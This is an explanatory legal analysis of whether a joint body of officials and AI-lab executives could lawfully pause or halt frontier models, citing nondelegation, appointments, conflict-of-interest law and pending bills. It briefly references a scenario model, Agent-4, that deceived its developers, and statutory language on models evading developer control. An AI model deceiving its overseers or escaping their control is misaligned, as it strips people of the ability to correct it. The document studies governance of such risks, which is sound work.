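If OpenAI let a joint body that included executives from rival labs decide which models it releases, the foundation's directors would have to justify the arrangement to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities and negotiated the terms of the 2025 restructuring. Ordinary shareholders would have little basis to object to a safety decision that cost them money, but an attorney general could reasonably ask how the arrangement served the mission.

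Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trust doesn't run the company or approve models, so it couldn't carry out a joint body's vote itself, but it could replace directors for ignoring the vote or following it too readily. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

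Anthropic spent much of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public. A listing would let far more investors challenge how its directors balance profit and public benefit, because many funds could meet the $2 million threshold. It would also make a joint body harder to keep secret. A company selling shares must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a committee that could veto new models would clearly meet that test. If the prospectus left the committee out, people who bought the shares could sue for their losses. Investors who bought after reading about it would have much weaker grounds for complaint.

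### Lawsuits over AIG and Intel

Starr International, run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, had been AIG's largest shareholder before the rescue. It sued the government in 2011 for tens of billions of dollars. In *Starr International Co. v. United States*, it argued that the law let the Federal Reserve charge interest on an emergency loan but not demand ownership of the borrower. It also argued that the government had used a later reverse stock split, which combined every 20 shares into one, to get around shareholders' right to vote on issuing more stock.

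In 2015, Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims agreed that the government had taken the stock without legal authority. But he awarded Starr nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and its shares would have been worthless. He rejected the claim about the stock split.

In 2017, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, overturned Starr's partial victory. It held that the claim over the stock belonged to AIG, because AIG had issued the shares and any harm to shareholders came through the company. AIG's board had already decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so there is no final ruling on whether the government can demand equity when a statute only lets it lend.

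Starr had also sued the New York Fed for breaching the duties that Delaware law imposes on controlling shareholders. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that those duties couldn't apply to the rescue because they conflicted with the bank's public role. Officials who used a government stake to enforce a joint body's vote would probably make the same argument.

An Intel shareholder has avoided Starr's main problem by suing on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, asks the court to cancel the government's shares. He argues that no law allowed the Commerce Department to acquire them, that Intel received nothing of value, and that the directors gave in because they feared Trump would attack them as he had attacked Tan. He also objects that the voting agreement gave the directors a large block of supportive votes.

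Intel's own board papers support the claim that the government pressured the board. David Shapiro, the Commerce lawyer whom Trump later put on US Steel's board, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could say no, but warned that "rejection will have consequences" (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants.

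Paisner's claim that Intel got nothing seems overstated. By his own account, Intel had earned only about $850 million of the unpaid money under its main grant by the end of June 2025. Most of the remaining $5.7 billion still depended on finishing construction projects, and the deal largely removed those conditions. His argument about legal authority is stronger. Intel itself warned investors that a court or Congress might find the transaction unauthorized.

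A former Pentagon official at the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the lawsuit, saying Intel's shareholders were doing what Congress seemed unable to do. The Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware's Court of Chancery to federal court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing for December 10, 2026.

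A lab's shareholders could bring a similar suit to challenge a contract or golden share that gave a joint body its power. They would first have to show that the directors couldn't fairly decide whether the company should sue, which is difficult unless the directors gained something personally or were too afraid to refuse. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some internal records if they have a proper purpose, which can help them find evidence. Intel at first refused Paisner's request for records, but he later obtained board minutes. Shareholders are therefore likely to read whatever a lab's directors write down about a committee's vote.

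Starr's case lasted more than six years, and nearly nine months after Paisner sued, the court had not ruled on Intel's motion to dismiss. A shareholder who wanted to stop a 60-day pause would therefore have to persuade a judge to suspend the committee's power at the start of the case.

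## The Amtrak cases and company executives who hold public power

A joint body could bind labs that never agreed to let outsiders vote on their models. If executives from OpenAI and Google vote on whether Anthropic may release a model, they are using government power against a competitor. This is the weakest point of a joint body because the objection is constitutional. Congress could fill a gap in the DPA or in export controls by passing a law, but it can't authorize companies to regulate their rivals as they please.

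The private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from handing its power over others to private parties without supervising them, and the Appointments Clause governs how the government chooses federal officers. A company executive with a binding vote has trouble satisfying both rules. If the executive is still a private citizen, a rival can challenge the vote under the private nondelegation doctrine. If the vote makes the executive a federal officer, the rival can challenge the appointment based on who made it.

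### The coal cases

The private nondelegation doctrine comes mainly from *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's soft coal, together with more than half of the miners, set working conditions for the whole industry. Smaller producers had to comply or lose their customers. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it gave power to "private persons whose interests may be and often are adverse" to those of others in the same business.

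Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that still let producers propose minimum coal prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the law because the commission made the final decision.

The Supreme Court in 1936 was unusually hostile to economic regulation, and later justices abandoned much of the reasoning in *Carter Coal* about Congress's power over commerce. But judges still rely on the decision when they object to companies regulating their competitors, including in a long dispute over Amtrak, the national passenger railroad.

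### Amtrak and the freight railroads

Freight railroads own about 97% of the track Amtrak uses, and federal law requires them to let Amtrak's trains go first. Passenger trains often ran late anyway, so in 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, a government regulator, to write performance standards together. If they couldn't agree within 180 days, either could ask for an arbitrator, whose decision would be binding.

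The standards they issued in 2010 required Amtrak's trains to run on time 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the route and year. The standards also allowed a freight railroad to cause at most 900 minutes of delay for every 10,000 miles a train traveled. If a train fell short for two quarters in a row, another agency could investigate and make a freight railroad pay Amtrak damages for failing to give Amtrak's trains priority. The freight railroads' trade association sued.

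Judge Brown (2013), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*, ruled for the freight railroads. She imagined that Congress had let General Motors and the Transportation Department jointly write rules for all carmakers. The government's lawyer had accepted at the hearing that this would be constitutional, but Brown disagreed. Private companies may advise a regulator or work under its direction, she wrote, but Amtrak had as much power as the regulator, which couldn't adopt its own version of the standards without Amtrak's permission. She also worried that elected officials could blame a private company for unpopular rules that they had let it write.

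The U.S. Supreme Court set that decision aside in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) because Amtrak isn't really private. Congress declared by statute that Amtrak is not a government agency, but the Court looked at who controls it. The government owned most of its stock, the president appointed most of its board, and Congress set many of its goals and had given it more than $41 billion over 43 years.

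No frontier lab comes close to meeting this description. Even if the government held 5% of OpenAI, private directors would still run the company. If the government did control a lab as thoroughly as it controls Amtrak, the lab would gain little, because the Constitution would then restrict the lab itself. In an earlier case, the Court held that Amtrak must respect the First Amendment when it decides which art to display in a station.

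The case returned to the D.C. Circuit, where Brown (2016), in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*, ruled for the freight railroads again on two new grounds. The first was due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the government. Amtrak had a legal duty to maximize its revenue and competed with the freight railroads for scarce track, so it couldn't fairly regulate them, even as part of the government. The second was the arbitrator's appointment. An arbitrator whose decision nobody could review had to be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, but Congress had let an agency choose one.

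The due process ruling matters most for a joint body. A president could try to avoid the private nondelegation doctrine by swearing in the head of a lab as a federal official. But a rival could still complain about self-interest as long as the official kept a job or shares at the lab.

In the last round, the D.C. Circuit had to decide how much of the 2008 law to strike down. In *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*, Judge Millett (2018) struck down only the arbitration clause. Without an arbitrator, Amtrak couldn't impose anything that the regulator opposed, and she saw nothing wrong with a self-interested company helping to write rules if a neutral agency could stop it. Judge David Tatel dissented because he thought Brown had objected to Amtrak having any role in writing the standards. His reading has some support, since Brown had written that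 government oversight wouldn't have saved the law in *Carter Coal*. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2019, which left Millett's ruling in place.

That ruling gives a joint body only limited support. Millett counted in Amtrak's favor its place in the government and its public duties, which lab executives lack. The standards were also general rules for an industry, and as Brown noted, courts demand more impartiality from officials who decide a particular party's case. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed that a state board of independent optometrists was too biased to hear charges that could have driven optometrists employed by a rival business out of the market. A vote to halt one lab's model is more like that hearing than like setting a standard for train delays.

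The government could cite another optometry case, *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), in which the Court let Texas reserve a majority of its optometry board for members of one professional group, because nobody has a right to a sympathetic regulator. But the challengers objected to the board's makeup and hadn't shown that its members would abuse their power. A lab could probably offer stronger evidence of abuse if its three largest competitors had voted to shut down its best model.

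### What government supervision cures

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private corporation that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2022, it ordered the firm Alpine Securities to stop certain practices. It later accused Alpine of disobeying the order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the decision.

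In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the case. It found that Alpine would probably win its private nondelegation argument on that point. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* says the problem arises "in one narrow set of circumstances", and Notice & Comment's *DC Circuit Review* notes that the judges avoided the larger questions about FINRA's power. The majority let the rest of the proceeding continue because Alpine hadn't shown that the proceeding itself would cause irreparable harm. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

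The timing of government review would be a problem for a joint body too. A lab could lose its customers within weeks of an order to stop serving a model, so a government official would need to review the committee's vote before the order took effect.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court was fairly generous to the government about how closely an official must check a private body's work. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit, whose board includes people from the industry, estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those estimates to set the companies' payments. The Court upheld the system 6–3 because the FCC relies on the nonprofit only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission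 v. Consumers’ Research*. The FCC also appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures, according to Oyez, which summarizes Supreme Court cases.

Under the FCC's own rules, the estimates take effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days. A commerce secretary who usually accepted a committee's recommendations could cite this case to defend them, as long as the secretary was free to reject them. But estimating a fund's expenses is mostly arithmetic, and a court might expect the secretary to look more closely at a decision that could ruin a company.

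Officials also need the power to change what the private group proposes. In 2020, Congress let a private authority write national rules for horse racing and allowed the Federal Trade Commission only to check that they were consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court struck the arrangement down in 2022. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission power to change the rules, and the courts that considered the new version agreed that this fixed the rulemaking problem.

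### When an executive becomes an officer

*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) set the basic test for who counts as an officer of the United States. Congress had created the Federal Election Commission with six voting members and let its own leaders choose four of them. The Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law must be appointed as the Constitution prescribes. The commission's members could keep gathering information and writing reports, but they couldn't make rules or bring enforcement cases until the president nominated them and the Senate confirmed them.

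In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court added that an officer must hold a continuing position, and applied the test to judges who worked inside the SEC. These judges ran hearings and wrote decisions, and the Court held that they were officers even though the SEC could review those decisions. Raymond Lucia won a new hearing before a different judge because SEC staff had chosen the first one. A lab that lost a committee vote could ask for the same remedy, which would require the committee to start again with properly appointed members.

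There are two kinds of officer. The president must nominate principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under a principal officer's supervision. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges whom the commerce secretary had appointed. They could cancel a patent, and no superior could reverse their decisions. The Court held that inferior officers can't have such unreviewable power, so it let the head of the patent office review the judges' decisions.

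Executives on a permanent committee whose votes bound other labs would almost certainly be officers, and probably principal officers if nobody could overrule the committee. In the 2015 Amtrak case, Justice Samuel Alito argued that every voting member of a body that heads an agency must be a principal officer, because any of them might cast the deciding vote. No other justice joined his opinion, but later that year Congress required Senate confirmation for every voting member of Amtrak's board. Alito also thought that people who run part of the government should take an oath to support the Constitution and receive a commission from the president.

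The Supreme Court allowed a more lenient route in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), which concerned a panel of volunteer medical experts who decide which preventive services insurers must cover for free. The Court held that the panel's members were inferior officers, whom the health secretary could appoint, because the secretary could dismiss them and block their recommendations. Congress could let the commerce secretary appoint lab executives on similar terms, but their votes would then stand only if the secretary allowed it.

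The government might argue that a committee formed for a single crisis isn't a continuing office. That might defeat an Appointments Clause claim, but the executives would then be private citizens deciding what a competitor may do. The Oversight Committee that *AI 2027* describes in October 2027 mostly avoids both problems, because its executives vote on their own company's model under a contract it signed. Both problems arise if a committee like the larger one in the slowdown ending gives orders to a company that hasn't agreed to join.

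### The conflict-of-interest crime

An executive who accepted a proper appointment would be subject to a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208. It forbids executive branch officials from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer. Giving advice or a recommendation counts as taking part. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a willful violation.

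A "particular matter" includes a decision about one company or about a small group such as the frontier labs. It doesn't include very broad policy, so the head of a lab might be allowed to discuss national strategy toward China. But lab executives would be barred from nearly every vote on a model. An OpenAI executive couldn't vote on OpenAI's next release, or on a rival's if a delay would predictably bring OpenAI more customers. If all the executives on a committee had to withdraw from those votes, only the officials would decide.

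Executives who join the government part time usually become special government employees, who may work up to 130 days a year. They can keep their outside jobs, but section 208 still applies to them. The law allows two main kinds of waiver.

- The official who appoints someone can find in writing that the person's financial interest isn't substantial enough to affect their work.
- For a special government employee on an advisory committee, the appointing official can instead certify that the government's need for the person outweighs the conflict.

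The advisory committee waiver is much easier to justify for the head of a lab, but it wouldn't cover a committee that makes binding decisions. The other waiver would require an official to write that a stake worth millions or billions of dollars is too small to matter. Administrations have been willing to stretch this standard. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then its part-time AI czar, waivers for AI and cryptocurrency matters. The public can request copies of waivers, so a rival lab could read the reasoning.

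Only the Justice Department can prosecute under section 208, and it is unlikely to pursue executives the president has just invited to join a committee. But it generally has five years to bring charges, which gives a later administration time to reconsider. Courts can also undo what an adviser with a conflict of interest helped to arrange. In *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a contract for a power plant because an unpaid government consultant who worked on it was also an executive at a bank that expected to finance the plant.

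A White House waiver would protect the executive from prosecution, but it wouldn't resolve a rival's due process claim. Anthropic could still argue that a competitor with shares in OpenAI should not vote on Anthropic's model. An executive could solve both problems by resigning from the lab and selling the shares. The joint body would still have that person's expertise, but the person would no longer represent the lab.

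Companies can avoid section 208 by sending people to an advisory committee as their representatives. Ethics rules don't treat these people as government employees, because they are there to speak for their industry. This works only if they just give advice and officials make the decisions.

### Four ways to include executives

The legal risk depends mostly on whether an official can stop or change what the executives want. The table ranks four designs from safest to riskiest, assuming the committee's decisions bind labs that haven't agreed to them.

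| Design | Closest precedents | Main weakness | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives advise and an official decides | *Sunshine Anthracite*, *Consumers' Research* | The official may approve everything without looking | Low |
| Executives vote in a minority | None very close | Executives decide the result when officials disagree | Moderate to high |
| Executives hold a veto | *Currin* and *Roberge*, which point in opposite directions | A company may be able to block a rival | High, with one exception |
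| Executives vote as equals | *Carter Coal* and the 2013 and 2016 Amtrak rulings | Executives can impose decisions on rivals | Very high |

The only design that the Supreme Court has clearly approved is one in which company executives just give advice. Advisory committees must follow rules on open meetings and balanced membership, but a breach of these rules is easier to fix than a constitutional violation. The official who makes the decisions should write down independent reasons for each one, especially if it hurts a competitor of the advisers' companies.

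Company executives with a minority of the votes can still decide the outcome when the officials don't vote together. On a committee of six officials and four executives, for example, if the officials split 4–2, the four executives can join the two dissenters and win 6–4, against the wishes of most of the officials. The government could prevent this by requiring a Senate-confirmed secretary to approve every decision, with the power to change it. The committee's votes would then be effectively advisory, which would reduce the risk.

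The risk of a veto depends on what it blocks. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which the agriculture secretary's tobacco rules applied in a market only if two-thirds of its growers approved. The growers could block the rules but not write them. If lab executives could only block new restrictions on the whole industry, the government could rely on *Currin*, and that veto might be safer than a minority vote. A veto for one company would be harder to defend, because *Currin* involved a vote by a large group of growers.

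A veto over releases is much more dangerous. If no lab could release a model without the committee's approval, an executive with a veto could keep a competitor's product off the market. *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928) concerned a Seattle ordinance that allowed a home for the elderly poor in certain areas only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property agreed. The Court struck down the requirement because the neighbors could refuse for selfish reasons and no official could overrule them. A lab that needed its rivals' approval to release a model could object on much the same grounds.

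Giving officials and executives equal votes combines the problems of the other designs. On a committee of five officials and five executives, the executives could order a rival to stop training if one official joined them, and they could block anything the officials proposed. The executives would probably be principal officers because no Senate-confirmed official could reverse the committee's decisions. Senate confirmation would solve the appointment problem, but not the due process problem created by the executives' obvious interest in the outcome.

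The enlarged committee in *AI 2027*, which may have as many executives as officials, comes close to this last design. It also includes the president. If the rules let him reject or change any result, the executives' votes would legally be recommendations to him, and the committee would be much more likely to survive a court challenge. But a lab that joined to share control of frontier AI could then only try to persuade the president.

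## A new statute and the other powers of Congress

Congress could give a joint body power over every frontier lab in the country, including labs that have never signed a government contract. Congress couldn't give lab executives an equal vote on decisions about their rivals, because the objections in the Amtrak cases are constitutional and a statute can't override them, but it could choose from many other designs. The best-known model is the commission that Congress put in charge of atomic energy in 1946.

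### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Manhattan Project, the army's wartime program to build the atomic bomb, had no statute of its own. President Truman asked Congress for one in October 1945. The War Department supported a bill to create a part-time commission that could include military officers, but many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. Congress passed a different bill, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946.

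The Act created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. The commissioners couldn't hold any other job. The commission became the sole owner of the country's bomb material and of nearly all the plants that produced it.

Private companies still did much of the work, but as contractors. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Outsiders could also sit on the nine-member General Advisory Committee. In 1949, when the president of Bell Labs was a member, the committee advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. A few months later, Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead.

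An AI commission on this model would cost far more to set up. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb plants, but private investors own the frontier labs, and OpenAI alone was valued at about $850 billion in March 2026. If Congress transferred the labs' models and datacenters to a commission, the Constitution would require just compensation. A commission that could only license or halt models would be much cheaper, because courts rarely treat safety regulation as a taking.

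The Atomic Energy Commission also had a conflict of interest. In 1954, Congress let companies own reactors and made the commission responsible for both promoting the industry and keeping it safe. Critics thought the commission was too lenient, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A joint body would have a similar conflict from the start if its members included executives who sell AI and officials who buy it.

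### The FRONTIER Act

Of the bills in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest to authorizing an order to stop using a model like Agent-4. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a lab's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues in July 2026.

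A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading its developer's control. Evidence that a model was deceiving its developers might not be enough to show a catastrophic risk, because the secretary would also have to connect the deception to harm on that scale.

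An order would go through several steps.

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the lab receives it. The lab gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The lab has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
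3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The lab can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

A lab that violated an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties are much heavier than those in Title I of the DPA.

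The bill would also prevent courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except for claims that the section or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A lab with a strong argument that the secretary had misread the evidence could therefore have to wait 45 days for a judge to consider it.

A joint body could recommend an order, but the bill gives the final decision to the secretary alone. The secretary would have to consult the new under secretary for AI security but would not need that official's agreement. The largest labs would have to hire outside assessors, which must show they are independent of the AI industry. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

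The bill could even weaken a joint body based on another power. It would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use the DPA or an export-control letter for that purpose, though they might still use them for a lesser danger, such as a weakness in a model's safeguards. The ban on other methods also covers official actions that place conditions on a lab's internal use of a model. If OpenBrain had regretted its contract, it could have argued that this ban made the officials' votes against Agent-4 unenforceable. The government would reply that the limit came from OpenBrain's own promise.

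LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted the committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of December 5, 2026, there was no public sign of a House vote.

### Testing, bans and a board of experts

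Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws. Developers above a set level of computing power would have to submit their models before releasing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, but the bill doesn't expressly let the department reject a model that does badly. The program would also have to propose ways to control superintelligence, including nationalization, so the bill could lead to a second, much stronger law.

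Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act is even weaker. Labs would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. They wouldn't need the government's approval to release the model or have to fix what it found, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. Reason reported that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. These measures would leave a joint body much less to decide. If the ban covered Agent-4, a 6–4 vote to keep using it would have no effect, because the committee couldn't override the statute.

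None of these bills creates a board whose votes would bind a lab. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) has the clearest design for one. The paper considers how to make a single government-run AI project safer, but does not recommend creating such a project. It proposes that Congress, by statute, give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or block the project's riskiest steps. Its main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation. That board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department may reject, so the proposed board would have much more power.

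Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to vote at fixed checkpoints, including before training begins, before the project uses a new model internally and before the model gets access to more systems. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The paper doesn't specify the size of the supermajority, but a two-thirds rule would have blocked the committee's 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* to continue with Agent-4. Members who wanted to continue would also have the burden of persuading the others.

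The board would deal only with technical safety, so it wouldn't negotiate with China or decide how much AI help election candidates get. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing members from government and from research groups independent of the labs. She concedes that it is hard to say who counts as an expert on catastrophic AI risk. The labs probably employ many of the best-qualified people, but the board would have to exclude them to avoid the conflict of interest.

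Congress has created one AI committee, but it is a weak one. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires a Pentagon steering committee to plan how the department should evaluate and use advanced AI. The named members are all officials, but the law also lets the defense secretary add people from "innovation centers" in the defense field, and Congress defined an innovation ecosystem to include private companies. The secretary might therefore be able to invite someone from an AI lab.

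The steering committee has no staff or budget of its own (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). *The NDAA* found no public sign by the end of June that the Pentagon had met the April deadline for setting it up. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and it expires at the end of that year.

| Proposal or law | Who would decide | Power over a lab | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict a model | House bill, not passed |
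| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Require tests before release | Senate bill, not passed |
| Secure AI Act | Nobody, since release needs no approval | Require early access for the National Security Agency | Senate bill, not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by banning the systems itself | Outlaw some systems and pause others | Introduced, not passed |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Confirmed experts | Approve or block steps in a government project | Research proposal |
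| Section 1535 committee | Pentagon officials | None | Law until December 31, 2027 |

### Limits on what Congress can design

Members of Congress might want seats on a joint body. In 1986, Congress agreed to transfer Washington's two main airports to a regional authority if nine members of Congress could veto the authority's major decisions. The nine supposedly served as private individuals representing air travelers. In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Supreme Court struck down the arrangement 6–3. The Court reasoned that members of Congress couldn't hold the veto if it was an executive power, and that Congress had to exercise it by passing a law if it was legislative. Congress then reduced the board's powers, but a federal appeals court struck down that version too.

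Congress also can't keep a veto over a joint body's decisions. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed his student visa. A statute let either house of Congress reverse such decisions, and the House did so. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A law creating a joint body couldn't, for example, let the Senate cancel a pause by majority vote. But it could make every pause expire after 90 days unless officials justified a new one, as the FRONTIER Act does.

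Congress couldn't let a board with significant authority over labs choose its own members. Those members would be officers of the United States, and the Constitution doesn't let officers choose their colleagues. Bill text from Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes a board whose members would come from groups of "stakeholders", elect their own chair, vote on replacements for members who leave and get access to classified information. That arrangement can work if the board only gives advice.

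Independence from the president is the hardest thing for Congress to guarantee. Traditionally, Congress has let presidents dismiss members of regulatory commissions only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without claiming that she had done anything wrong. The Court agreed to decide whether he could do so in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It let him keep her out of office while it considered the case, and most of the justices seemed sympathetic to his position when they heard arguments in December 2025.

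Congress would therefore be unwise to design an AI commission that works only if its members have this protection from dismissal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court had already described *Humphrey's Executor* as a narrow exception for expert commissions without substantial executive power. A commission that could shut down a company's best product would have substantial executive power. Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse also uses as a model, in June 2025. If the president can dismiss the members of a joint body at will, he can replace those who vote against him and ask for another vote.

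The Federal Reserve might be an exception. Seven Senate-confirmed governors and five regional reserve bank presidents vote together on the committee that sets monetary policy, and private banks help choose the boards that appoint the regional presidents. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Supreme Court called the Federal Reserve "uniquely structured" and "quasi-private" and suggested that its members might keep their protection from removal. Supporters of a joint body could cite the Federal Reserve as an example of public and semi-private members voting together. But the regional presidents can't work for a commercial bank while they serve, and the committee sets policy for the whole economy rather than deciding whether one bank may sell a product. The Court also relied on a history of national banks dating to 1791, and AI has no comparable history.

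### Constraining a body Congress didn't create

If a president set up a joint body by executive order or contract, Congress could pass a bill to abolish it. But the president could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. Congress could more easily use powers that a single house can exercise alone.

The strongest of these powers is control of money. Agencies can't spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated, and either house can refuse to pass a spending bill. Congress can also forbid agencies to use their funds for a particular activity. In 2011, it barred the White House science office from spending money on direct dealings with China. The office hosted Chinese officials anyway, after the Justice Department advised that the ban was unconstitutional where it interfered with diplomacy. GAO concluded that the office had broken the law by spending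 about $3,500 on the meetings.

Congress could similarly forbid officials to use public money to attend a joint body's meetings or carry out its votes. The president would have a weaker constitutional objection, because a committee on American companies' models isn't diplomacy. But the ban wouldn't stop the executives from meeting at their own expense, and a lab could still choose to follow their decisions. The president might also veto the spending bill containing the ban, which could shut down much of the government.

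Congressional committees can subpoena records and witnesses, and courts rarely block these subpoenas in advance. Defying one is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is unlikely to charge officials for keeping the president's secrets. A committee can sue instead, but that is slow. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021. Company executives would be easier to question because they have less basis for claiming the president's privilege, and the committee could subpoena their companies' records too. Congress could therefore have used its subpoenas in *AI 2027* to get the Oversight Committee's minutes from OpenBrain, even if the White House refused to hand them over.

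The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees, or demand promises from them before confirming them. This wouldn't have much effect on a body like the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders use the positions they already hold. It would matter more if members of a joint body needed Senate confirmation to serve on it.

Congress usually needs a law to impose reporting duties, but those duties don't have to interfere with decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed". Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have three days to send Congress a copy of each emergency order. The 2026 defense act gives the Pentagon 30 days to explain any waiver of its autonomous weapons policy, including how long it expects the waiver to last.

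These duties achieve little unless someone in Congress follows up. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the section 1535 committee could become a "box-checking exercise". They see some hope in a March 2026 letter from Senator Jim Banks, who asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee's plans. Officials don't have to answer such a letter, but one who ignores it risks a hearing or a subpoena if the senator's party controls the relevant congressional committee.

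Expiry dates give Congress more leverage because the president has to come back for a renewal. The DPA will expire soon, for example, and Congress could refuse to renew it without a ban on using Title I to enforce a joint body's votes. But Congress also needs the DPA for ordinary defense work, so it may not be willing to let it lapse.

### After the November 2026 elections

Before the elections, Republicans controlled both houses, and Congress passed none of the main AI safety bills. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By late September,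 it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce the bill before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

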